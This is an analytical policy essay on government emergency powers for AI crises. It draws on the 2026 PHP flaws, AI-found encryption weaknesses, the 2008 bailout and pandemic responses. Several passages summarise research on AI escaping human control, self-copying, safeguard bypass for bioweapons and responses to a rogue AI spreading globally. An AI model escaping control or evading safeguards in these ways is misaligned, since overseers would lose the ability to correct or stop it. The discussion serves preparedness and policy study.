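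A company that picks and pays its own tester will probably get a lenient one. Kornbluh writes that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors would have the government assign testers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft goes further and would put the government's own evaluators inside AI companies. That would reduce the companies' influence but increase the executive branch's. An agency could instead assign independent testers by lot.

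Enforcement by citizens may also be weaker than it sounds. Federal courts hear cases only from people who can show a concrete injury, and fear of a future cyberattack might not qualify. State attorneys general would probably find it easier to sue if the statute authorised them.

### Would legislatures act in time?

Posner and Vermeule expect legislatures to act only after a crisis has begun, and Congress has so far proved them right on AI. But California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and they did so without waiting for an AI catastrophe.

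These laws mostly require companies to plan and report. In April, The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) objected that the California and New York measures deal with ongoing oversight but offer no procedure for a crisis, and that nobody had proposed legislation to create one. Lieu and Moran proposed such legislation three months later, and California has since received a proposal for a state shutdown power. Legislators can therefore prepare before a disaster, but they find it much easier to require a report than to stop a product.

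A law passed in good time can still start too late. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, while the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Until then, the emergency power would be the main part of the Act in force, and officials might get used to relying on it. Congress could avoid this by adding a few simple default rules that apply from the first day and expire when the detailed ones are ready.

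### Would the laws stay up to date?

A statute that fixes details, such as California's computing threshold, may become outdated sooner than a vague one. Kelly's framework would leave such details to the national laboratories and to defence, intelligence and health agencies. These bodies would set hazard levels for AI much as officials already do for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, and could revise them without a new vote.

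But the more the experts can revise, the more power returns to the executive. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Congress could reasonably leave the measurements to CAISI, but elected members should decide whether to permit such research at all, because that is a political question.

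Frazier's sunset clauses would force Congress to reconsider old rules, but if Congress cannot agree on a replacement, a safety rule expires even though the danger remains. It would be safer to let the technical details expire and keep the basic duty, so that companies would still have a crude rule to follow if Congress deadlocked.

CAISI would also need more people. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for drug oversight at the Food and Drug Administration. A deadline can make an understaffed agency finish sooner, but the agency may meet it by copying whatever the companies suggest.

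### Would governments improvise anyway?

Ackerman's supporters can reply with Hamilton's warning about weak governments, which seems to fit AI well. If a model started attacking hospitals tomorrow and no statute let the president stop it, his lawyers would probably stretch an old law, and the resulting powers might have no time limit or provision for review.

Recent experience in the states shows that this risk is real. Schwab (2026) reports in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* that all fifty governors used sweeping emergency measures during Covid, and that legislatures in many states then took emergency powers away from their governors. This shows that legislatures can recover power from an executive. It also means some governors will enter the next crisis with fewer lawful options than their predecessors had.

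Scarry would answer that she favours planning. She objects to plans that consist of choosing one person to obey. Frazier, too, wants his questions about kill switches answered before anyone uses one. Requiring developers to keep a working off switch does not by itself give the government new power, because the developers can use it themselves.

A developer may not want to switch off a popular model, because doing so costs money and could send customers to a rival, while much of the harm falls on other people. A default rule cannot fully solve this, since it covers only dangers that legislators could describe in advance. For other dangers, someone outside the company needs the authority to order a shutdown. The critics' arguments are better reasons to keep that authority narrow and brief than to refuse it.

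## Is a technological crisis like a war?

How closely a technological crisis resembles a war partly determines how narrow and brief a shutdown power can be. Hegseth told the Pentagon to approach AI risks as if the country were at war, and Ackerman expects most people to accept the word "war" if a president uses it. But a war combines several conditions, and a technological crisis may have only some of them.

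| Feature | War between states | Technological crisis | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable enemy | Another government | Often unknown, sometimes none | Ackerman, who wants a legal category apart from war |
| Recognisable end | Surrender or armistice | A finished repair, if the flaw is known | Supporters of sunset clauses |
| Who holds the information | Armies and intelligence agencies | Mostly companies | Kornbluh, who wants reporting duties in law |
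| Need for secrecy | Plans, until the operation | Flaws, until people have repaired them | Advocates of executive discretion, and Dyzenhaus if cleared reviewers can see the evidence |
| Undoing a mistake | Rarely possible | Often possible for a shutdown, never for a published secret | Advocates of speed, but only for shutdowns |
| Time to decide | Minutes to months | Hours to years | Scarry and Kornbluh, where the decision can wait or legislators can make it in advance |

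### The PHP repairs of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70 percent of websites. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) traces the trouble to 2024, when researchers found several worrying bugs that nobody could exploit, and the maintainers left them alone. Earlier in 2026, a security team called Calif, with some help from AI, built working attacks and reported them to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

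| Date | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The bugs stay unfixed | PHP's maintainers |
| Earlier in 2026 | Calif builds working attacks and reports them privately | Calif |
| 17 October | Amazon's sensors record an attempted attack | An unknown attacker |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | The fixes come out at the scheduled time | The PHP team |
| Around 21 October | The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limit access to their sites | Each site's operator |

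News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out the remaining details. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects advice from that day, including taking a site offline until its owner could update it. One PHP developer, who said "I sadly know too much," would say only that updating was the sole remedy.

No government appears to have used an emergency power. It is hard to see what one would have added, since a minister cannot produce a software fix by ordering one, and the operators with most to lose were already closing their own sites. The delays came before the fixes were written and after they were released. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team had known about the bug for those two years. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under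 Attack* (2026) reports that once the fixes existed, site operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had installed.

Compulsion might have helped with server owners who never update their software. Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers still ran old versions of PHP, and mass attack activity began shortly after the fixes came out. A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so publishing it protects people who install it but exposes everyone else. A power to make hosting companies disconnect outdated servers would have addressed that problem, though a legislature could write such a rule years before a crisis.

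*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the episode was a real emergency or mass hysteria. Whittaker thinks a wave of mass hacking was "largely averted". Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. As with any preventive measure, this could mean that the fixes worked or that the danger was exaggerated. But PHP's code is public, so anyone who doubts the danger can test the attack on an old version. Maintainers also did not treat every flaw as an emergency. Researchers described another serious one within days, and *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that it got no emergency patch.

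### Secret weaknesses in encryption

The second event began in secret, and much of it remains secret. On 2 December three US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies were the White House cyber office (ONCD), the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. All three saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer.

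Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and will move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Their statement doesn't mention any briefing for Congress.

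Outsiders could check very little of this.

| Claim or question | What the public could check |
|---|---|
| Are the weaknesses real? | Britain's cybersecurity agency calls them "new" and "valid" |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | Nothing official, only inferences and leaks |
| Is there an immediate threat? | The word of the agencies and companies |
| When did the companies find them? | Nothing |
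| Did the NSA know already? | Nothing |

Britain's confirmation is some evidence that the threat is real, because its agency has its own cryptographers. But *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, the agency referred questions to the NSA. It did not change its timetable, which requires the most important British systems to move to new encryption by the end of 2030.

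Experts guessed at the missing details, and Soghoian (2026) collects several of their guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two older methods that protect most web traffic. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the target might be certain elliptic curves. According to Bloomingbit's summary, the Financial Times reported that the work does not break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance. A company deciding which systems to replace first would need to know who was right. Soghoian understands that the people who know are sworn to secrecy, and fears that a rushed upgrade could break important systems.

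By contrast, Anthropic published its papers on the newer, post-quantum methods on 30 November, so outside cryptographers could assess them without taking the company's word. They soon judged the papers interesting but no threat to anything in use.

The companies could have proved more without giving away their methods. Encryption of this kind uses a public key and a matching secret one. A university could publish a new public key, and a company that had broken the algorithm could send back the secret key. However, this test would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it works only if the attack is feasible to carry out. A discovery that reduced the computation needed for an attack from an impossible amount to an enormous one would be important, but a company could demonstrate it only on a smaller version of the problem.

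### A pause without an order

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that proposed rules would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them. The NSA disputes accounts of the request, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

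If the sources are right, this is closer to emergency government than anything done over PHP, although nobody has declared an emergency. It would score badly on all five questions. A spy agency would have made the decision, for no stated period and on evidence outsiders cannot see, and no court or legislature would have an order to review. A request is formally weaker than an order, but a company may find it hard to refuse a government that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Some of the cooperation may be willing, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said publicly that the government was right to take such decisions.

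One source says Anthropic's work has been on hold since October. That would mean at least a month passed between the request and the public warning. This would have been enough time for a closed hearing in Congress, whereas people usually justify wartime speed by saying there is no time to consult anyone.

The pause has also set Anthropic back nearly two months in the race with China, according to one of the two sources, who notes that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The delay equals two-thirds of the American lead on that figure, or a little over a quarter on Epoch AI's average of seven months. Only cryptography research stopped, so the loss to AI development as a whole is much smaller. Still, people who want to win the race may disagree with people who want the government to act in secret. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead,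 because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

### Where the comparison with war fails

Both events began with old flaws rather than an enemy. The PHP flaws were more than ten years old, and the weaknesses in encryption, as Anthropic and OpenAI put it, "have always existed". A government cannot deter or negotiate with a mistake in software. It also has less reason to round up suspects, the same reason Ackerman worries less about emergency powers in epidemics. Advocates of speed can answer that a hostile state may be looking for the same flaws, which is a good reason to repair them quickly but does not explain why fewer people should decide how to repair them.

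A known flaw also has a more definite end than many wars do, because officials can measure how many systems still need the repair. The UK agency estimates that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. A legislature could therefore let a power lapse once repairs reach a set level, which supports Ackerman's side. But the British timetable runs for another four years. Under Ackerman's escalator, an emergency of that length would need about two dozen votes, nearly all requiring an 80 percent majority. A danger that lasts so long needs an ordinary statute and a budget, as Kornbluh and Frazier would say. Some of the planning had already happened. American national security systems faced a 1 January deadline under earlier encryption rules, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

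Posner and Vermeule want judges to defer to the executive because it knows more than they do, which is usually true in a war. In both of these cases, however, private researchers found the danger themselves. Two companies then reported the encryption weaknesses to the government, though the NSA may already have known of them. The NSA probably knows more about these weaknesses than a judge would, but mostly because it has seen evidence the judge has not. A court could remove much of that advantage by appointing cryptographers with security clearances, as Dyzenhaus's model suggests.

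The war comparison holds up best on secrecy. Publishing the attack on PHP a week early could have put millions of sites at risk, much as publishing a convoy's route would endanger the ships. But the PHP attack had to stay secret only until an afternoon in October, after which anyone could examine the flaw and the maintainers' conduct. An attack on encryption may have to stay secret for years, because so many devices use the old methods and adversaries already store intercepted messages in the hope of reading them later. Such long secrecy is a problem for anyone who relies on voters to restrain the executive.

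Officials can undo some mistakes more easily than others. A site that closes needlessly for an afternoon can reopen, and a developer can switch a model back on, although businesses that relied on the model lose money in the meantime. Officials can reasonably decide on such steps quickly and review them afterwards. An attack method cannot be withdrawn once it is published, so someone should review the decision before its release. A pause on defensive research falls in between, because the government can lift it but cannot recover the months of lost work.

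The time available to act varies more among wars, and among technological crises, than between the two. A president warned of incoming missiles has minutes, but Congress did not vote on using force against Iraq until January 1991, five months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In October 2026, website operators had hours to act, while PHP's maintainers had already had two years.

### The financial rescue of 2008

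A closer parallel may be the financial crisis of 2008, which also had no enemy. Banks, like AI companies, were private firms running systems that few officials understood, and they held most of the information about their own losses. Some secrecy was necessary because naming a weak bank could start a run on it.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a draft of its $700 billion plan, about three pages long. The House rejected a much longer bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell 777 points that day. The Senate passed a revised version on 1 October, the House followed on 3 October by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it within hours. The plan became law 13 days after the Treasury proposed it and only four days after the House defeat.

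The same law created a special inspector general and a Congressional Oversight Panel, and required regular audits by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. It released $350 billion in stages and let Congress try to block the other $350 billion. Under severe pressure, Congress rejected the original bill, changed it and set up its own investigators within two weeks.

The Treasury had spent much of the money before the investigators started work. It had put more than $100 billion into large banks by the end of October, but the Senate didn't confirm the inspector general until December. The panel could still reconstruct what had happened, and in February 2009 it estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for assets worth about $176 billion. Outsiders can make such estimates from records of prices and contracts, but a secret weakness in encryption leaves much less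 evidence for them to examine.

Posner and Vermeule would point out that the executive did not wait those 13 days. The Federal Reserve had rescued AIG on 16 September, and the Treasury had guaranteed money-market funds three days later, both under old statutes. Those stopgaps gave Congress the time it used. The 2008 crisis therefore supports letting officials take the first limited steps alone while legislators decide on the large commitment, but it offers little support for letting officials do both.

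The parallel is imperfect because the government is less equipped for an AI crisis. Bank supervisors had staff inside the largest firms, decades of experience and a central bank that could lend almost without limit. CAISI is tiny by comparison, and an AI agency in the same position might not know what to do first.

### What would need a decision within hours

Researchers have tried to identify which AI emergencies would leave governments almost no time to act. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) looked for gaps in the US government's ability to detect, prevent and respond to three scenarios: an AI system escaping human control, foreign actors stealing a powerful model, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The study predates models that find serious software flaws by themselves, so its account of AI capabilities is out of date,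 but its questions about government readiness are still relevant.

In the theft scenario, an hour may decide whether the thieves get the whole model, because somebody can still cut the connection while they are copying it. Once they have a complete copy, officials face less urgent questions, such as whom to warn and how to respond to the state responsible. In the biological scenario, if the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can block the dangerous requests or withdraw the model the same day. If people have already downloaded it, the government's urgent work is with laboratories and suppliers of genetic material.

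RAND, an American research organisation, has since concentrated on loss of control over AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani et al., 2025) divides the response into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Escalation means getting the warning from the engineer who notices a problem to a person with authority to act. The paper recommends that governments and developers agree in advance on what counts as an incident and whom to tell. They can do this without emergency powers. If they don't, a minister who can sign an emergency order within an hour may still learn of the danger three weeks late.

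A RAND exercise published the same year, *Infinite Potential*, cast players as senior national security officials during a large cyberattack of uncertain origin. Their responses depended heavily on whether they thought a foreign state, a criminal group or an uncontrolled AI was behind it. A government that assumes it is at war might retaliate against the wrong country in the hours when it knows least. It could safely use those hours to warn hospitals, isolate damaged networks and ask developers to check their systems.

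In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND considered much more drastic responses to an AI that had already spread around the world. These included shutting down the internet and using a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. He found the available tools inadequate and their side effects severe. The comparison with war is strong here because a decision to use them could be urgent and irreversible. It is also the kind of decision that most needs a second person's consent, arranged beforehand.

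The SAFE AI Act draft and Lieu and Moran's bill are both based on the view that some shutdown orders cannot be delayed. As far as outsiders can tell, neither PHP nor the encryption findings required such an order, so they are better evidence about repairs and secrecy than about shutdowns.

### Timelines that would settle it

Detailed timelines of real incidents would inform this argument more than further analogies. Each should record at least when an insider first saw the danger, when the government learned of it, when serious harm could have begun, when somebody decided what to do, when the measure took effect, and when the public found out. Researchers could then check how often a vote within seven days would have delayed a useful government action. If such delays were common, advocates of wartime speed would have a strong case. If companies made most of the urgent decisions, as they did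 with PHP, drills and reporting duties would matter more.

The collection would have to include false alarms and near misses, because governments like to publish emergencies they handled well, and a sample of those would make fast action look better than it is. California may supply part of the record, because its 2025 law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. For the encryption case, the most useful documents would be the dated reports Anthropic and OpenAI sent to the government and any NSA request to stop work. A congressional committee could examine them in secret now and publish the dates once the repairs are far enough along.

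## Are authoritarian states faster, and do they do better?

Dated records of AI incidents could show whether a vote would have delayed a useful order, but not whether a state without votes would have done better. The argument from competition rests on the assumption that it would. The evidence on this comes from two centuries of wars, the Covid pandemic and the short history of AI rules. The war data cover many countries but contain almost nothing about how long governments took to decide. The pandemic data give the exact day of each decision, but some of the death counts needed to judge those decisions are unreliable. The AI data include dates for rules and plans but very few results, because no government is known to have handled a large AI disaster.

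### Who wins wars

In *Powerful Pacifists* (1992), David Lake found that democracies were more likely than not to beat autocracies in war. He thought this was because rulers in a democracy find it harder to enrich themselves at society's expense. Before political scientists began counting wins and losses, most Western writers thought democracies were at a disadvantage, according to *Democracy and Victory* (Desch 2002). John F. Kennedy, for example, believed that a democracy was at a disadvantage against a system of government "built primarily for war".

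Lake used a standard list of wars since 1815 and counted a state as a democracy if it scored at least 6 on an index that runs from −10 to 10. Desch repeated the count with newer data and found 31 wars involving democracies. Three were draws, and democracies won 23 of the other 28, or 82 percent.

Reiter and Stam, in *Democracies at War* (2002), found that democracies won about 80 percent of their wars. Democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started, but 63 percent of those in which they were attacked. Dictatorships won 60 percent of the wars they started and 34 percent of those in which they were attacked.

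Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, attributes the gap mainly to which wars leaders choose to start. An elected leader who starts a war and loses it will probably lose office, so such leaders attack only when confident of winning. A dictator can survive a defeat through repression, and so can risk a war with worse odds. Elected leaders also get better information, because the press can criticise a plan and generals can give bad news without fearing for their careers. The book adds that soldiers from democratic societies show more initiative in battle.

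None of this is evidence that democracies decide quickly. If they win more often because they decline doubtful wars, they benefit from being hard to rush. That benefit may not carry over to a technological crisis, because a government can't prevent somebody from finding a flaw in its hospitals' software simply by declining to act, as it can avoid invading a neighbour. Wars in which democracies were attacked are the better comparison, but Reiter and Stam's data include only 19. Democracies won 12 of them, or 63 percent. If three of those victories had gone the other way, the rate would have been 47 percent.

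### Do the war results hold up?

Desch doubts that the type of government had much to do with these victories. Lake counts the Second World War as a single democratic win, but Desch divides it into at least three wars. In the first, fought in May and June 1940, Germany decisively beat Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, though it had only about 80 percent of their population and iron and steel production. In the second, the Soviet Union supplied most of the strength that defeated Germany in Europe. The third was the war in the Pacific. This objection is stronger against Lake than against Reiter and Stam, who split the war into phases.

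Desch also notes that the stronger side won nearly 71 percent of wars between states from 1800 to 1998. In his recount of Reiter and Stam's cases, the more democratic side won 36 of 51 wars, also 71 percent. Rich countries are often both strong and democratic, so the two figures may partly reflect the same victories.

Another problem is how to count wars that nobody won. Adding the three draws to Desch's first count lowers the democracies' success rate from 82 to 74 percent. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, reanalysed the data with draws included and found that the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant, for attackers or for targets. One of the omitted draws was Vietnam. Downes shows that President Lyndon Johnson's senior officials expected escalation to bring a long and costly stalemate. Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he feared that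 withdrawal would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic programme. Electoral pressure helped push him into a bad war, much as the models of posturing presidents predict.

Reiter accepts that Vietnam may be an exception and defends the theory in four other disputed wars. In each, he argues, the attack was popular and had the opposition's approval. He also concedes that leaders sometimes have to plan a war in secret, which prevents the open debate that is supposed to improve their judgement. This concession matters more for emergency government than the disputed wars do, because a democracy that handles an AI threat among forty cleared officials would also give up open debate.

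Scholars still disagree about how well democracies fight, but the range of disagreement is fairly narrow. Reiter and Stam think democracies win more often, while Desch and Downes think the evidence for that is weak. Desch says he is not defending the older belief that democracies fight worse. The best example of authoritarian speed in war is still Germany's defeat of France in about six weeks. Even that example is complicated, because historians give much of the credit to German junior officers who acted without waiting for orders.

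### Who imposed restrictions first in 2020?

The pandemic is a more direct test of authoritarian speed because researchers recorded the day each government closed schools or banned gatherings. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) studied 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from mid-January to the end of March 2020. It scored each country's electoral democracy from 0 to 100. For every extra point, a country that had not yet adopted a measure was about 6 percent less likely to adopt it on any given day.

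They call this "slightly slower", but the effect compounds. A country ten points more democratic than another would be about half as likely to act on a given day, since 0.939 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.53. Ten points is close to the normal spread among these countries. The estimate is also very uncertain, and the margin of error runs from a 1 percent reduction to a reduction of about 72 percent.

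Neighbours' decisions mattered at least as much as a country's level of democracy. Each earlier adoption in the same region raised a country's daily chance of adopting a measure by 32 percent, so two or three neighbours could offset a ten-point difference in democracy. Around 80 percent of the countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March. Sebhatu and colleagues think many were copying each other under uncertainty, in which case some may have closed too early and others too late.

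A study of OECD members compares strong democracies with weaker ones such as Hungary and Turkey, and leaves out China. Broader studies mostly find similar results.

| Study | Countries | Finding on democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sebhatu and colleagues | 36 | Stronger democracies acted later |
| Redlin (2022), *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* | 173 | Democracies imposed milder measures, and later |
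| Chen and colleagues | 152 | Democracy did not predict speed |

The third result comes from the list of studies in Sorsa and Kivikoski's *COVID-19 and democracy* (2023), a review of early research. A fourth study, *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission*, also found that less democratic countries acted earlier on average, but it measured each country's response time from its first detected case. A country that tests little detects its first case late and so appears to respond quickly. That may be why countries rated as poorly prepared for an epidemic took 10 days on average to act, while well-prepared ones took 22. The same study found that poorer countries acted sooner, but Redlin found that richer ones did.

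Autocracies were probably somewhat quicker to impose restrictions. This is reasonable evidence that authoritarian states decide and act faster, though the studies measure differences of days or at most a few weeks.

### Three weeks in Wuhan

China's response in January 2020 shows that an authoritarian government can be both fast and slow. On 23 January the government closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, within hours of announcing the decision. No democracy had done anything similar on that scale. But the government had already lost about three weeks.

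On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat that several patients had an illness like SARS, which had killed hundreds of people in China in 2003. Police summoned him on 3 January and made him sign a statement that he had spread untrue claims. State television had already reported that the police had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was passing between people. Li caught it and died on 7 February. A government inquiry later found that the reprimand was improper.

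Some information still got out. Wuhan closed the market linked to the first cases on 1 January, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January. But officials held back the evidence that the virus was spreading from person to person, which other governments most needed to know. Shengjie Lai and colleagues later estimated in *Nature* that China would have had 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its measures one week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had introduced them three weeks earlier. These are model estimates, but the differences are large enough to suggest that no plausible speed in building hospitals or closing roads could have made up for the delay.

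Democracies also wasted time, but at a different stage. By 23 January their governments could see on television how seriously China took the danger, yet most waited until March to act. They had a free press and independent scientists, and were slow mainly in deciding what to do.

### Counting the dead

Early research seemed to show that autocracies also saved more lives. Annaka (2021), in *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases*, calls this the "efficient autocracy" view, which holds that governments can take drastic measures when they need not worry about individual rights. Autocracies did report fewer deaths.

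Governments decide which deaths to report, which makes official figures hard to compare. Some counted only patients who had tested positive before they died, some only those who died in hospital, and some only those who died within about four weeks of the test. Such rules can lower the official count without anyone inventing a number. Suppose two countries each lose 100 people per 100,000 to the virus, but one tests widely and records 90 of those deaths while the other tests little and records 30. The second country's official death rate would be a third of the first's, even though their actual death rates were the same.

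Excess mortality avoids this problem by comparing all deaths in a period with the number expected from earlier years. *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) used it to study March 2020 to December 2021, adjusting for infection rates, age, vaccination, income, the strictness of restrictions and government effectiveness. The table gives the estimated difference in monthly deaths per 100,000 people between a country at the top of a 0-to-1 scale of liberal democracy and one at the bottom.

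| Measure | 93 countries with the best data | All 158 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Official Covid deaths | 4.5 more in the democracy | 3.6 more |
| Excess deaths | 10.7 fewer | 5.3 fewer |
| Excess deaths minus official deaths | 15.1 fewer | 8.9 fewer |

The result in the last row is the most reliable because it is statistically significant in both samples. Neumayer and Plümper put the difference between the most and least democratic countries that exist at 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people a month, or 6,350 missing deaths a month in a country of 50 million. They think the most likely explanation is that autocracies under-report deaths, because they control the health authorities and the press. They cannot prove intent for any single country except Belarus, whose figures they consider plainly fabricated.

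The evidence that democracies did better is weaker. The figure of 10.7 only just passes a lenient statistical test, and the 5.3 in the larger sample could be due to chance. So the apparent autocratic advantage disappears, but Neumayer and Plümper slightly overstate the case for a democratic one. A one-point rise on the World Bank's scale of government effectiveness, which runs from roughly −2.5 to 2.5, was associated with 5.8 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 a month, a much firmer result. A competent civil service may matter more than whether voters can remove the government.

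Excess mortality has its own biases. Lockdowns nearly eliminated influenza, which lowered total deaths in strict countries. Many poor countries, which are more often autocracies, do not register deaths promptly, so the best data under-represent them. Turkey stopped publishing its total deaths. When totals are missing, the World Health Organization estimates them with a model that uses the official Covid count as one input, so a government that reports too few Covid deaths also lowers its estimated excess mortality. Most of these gaps probably make autocracies' results look better than they were.

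*Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) concluded more confidently that higher democracy scores were associated with fewer excess deaths. It covered 80 countries in 2020, before vaccines were widely available. The strongest link was with political culture, where each extra point out of ten was associated with about 33 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. This may reflect trust between citizens and government more than courts or elections. However, only ten of the 80 countries were authoritarian, so the study mainly shows that stronger democracies did better than weaker ones.

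### The end of zero-COVID

China is the best evidence for an authoritarian advantage and also a good example of its drawbacks. For nearly three years it kept Covid-19 almost entirely out through mass testing, closed borders and lockdowns, while over a million people died of it in the United States. In November 2022 crowds in many cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the controls, and on 7 December the government dropped most of these measures.

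China was badly prepared for this. Only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster, although the country had had vaccines for two years. The authorities reported about 60,000 Covid deaths in hospitals for the first five weeks. In a 2023 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. The government had not released the figures they needed, so they worked from obituaries published by Chinese universities and from internet searches.

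The central estimate for China is about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with an official American toll of about 330 by early 2023. Unless the true Chinese figure is near or above the top of the range, China lost far fewer people for its size than the United States did, even counting its chaotic exit from zero-Covid. Defenders of authoritarian speed are right to cite this difference.

Neumayer and Plümper note that Australia and New Zealand, both democracies, also kept deaths very low during the pandemic, as China did. They closed their borders early, vaccinated most adults and then reopened in stages. Being islands with small populations helped, but their experience shows that a government can act decisively at the start and still change course later.

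China's correction followed a pattern that *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls "threshold whiplash". Officials tighten controls around whatever the central government currently fears. When the backlash becomes too harmful, the central government abruptly loosens the controls and uses propaganda to repair the damage. The reversal came quickly, about two weeks after the protests spread, but the government had no earlier warning that it would accept, such as an opposition party asking in mid-2022 why so many old people had no booster.

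### How long China and Europe took to regulate AI

China was much quicker than the European Union to impose obligations on the makers of chatbots. Both had to decide what to do about such systems after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

| | China: generative AI | EU: general-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Draft published | 11 April 2023 | 21 April 2021, for the AI Act as a whole |
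| Rules adopted | 10 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 |
| Duties take effect | 15 August 2023 | 2 August 2025 |
| Time from ChatGPT's release | 258 days | 976 days |
| Who adopted the rules | Seven government agencies | The European Parliament and 27 governments |

The Chinese rules took effect almost two years before the European ones. Starting in 2021 did not help the EU much, because the original draft had very little on general-purpose models and legislators had to add most of those provisions during the negotiations. The Act also gave the European Commission no power to fine the makers of such models until August 2026.

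The comparison is a little unfair, however. China's measures are a short agency regulation, labelled "interim" in their title, and apply to services offered to the public. The AI Act is a statute that also covers hiring software, medical devices and police use of face recognition. A fairer comparison would be with a national AI law, which China doesn't have, so Europe is ahead on comprehensive law. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. In August 2026 a senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting only that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

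The EU is also unusually slow for a democracy, since it needs agreement between a parliament and a council of national governments. California's 2025 law on frontier models took about nine months from introduction to signature, roughly as long as China needed after ChatGPT appeared. However, California's governor had vetoed a broader bill the year before.

Whether the quicker rules were better depends on their purpose. China's require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so part of what Beijing did quickly was censorship. Other Chinese rules would be useful in any country. Since March 2022, large platforms have had to file details of certain recommendation algorithms in a national registry and update the filings when the systems change, as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. A regulator with such filings already has some information about the systems when an emergency begins.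 Kornbluh and other supporters of reporting duties want American officials to have similar filings, for different purposes.

The agencies also listened to objections. The April draft made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, which no developer could guarantee. After a month of public comment, the final version asked companies to take effective steps to improve the data's truth and accuracy, and exempted systems not offered to the public. Autocracies do consult, at least with companies they want to succeed. A company that still objected would have had little chance of getting a court to strike the rule down.

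### China's plans for losing control of AI

China has also planned for the possibility that an AI system escapes human control. The steps so far are mostly guidance.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | A safety framework says future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | A second version adds the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and makes preventing loss of control a principle |
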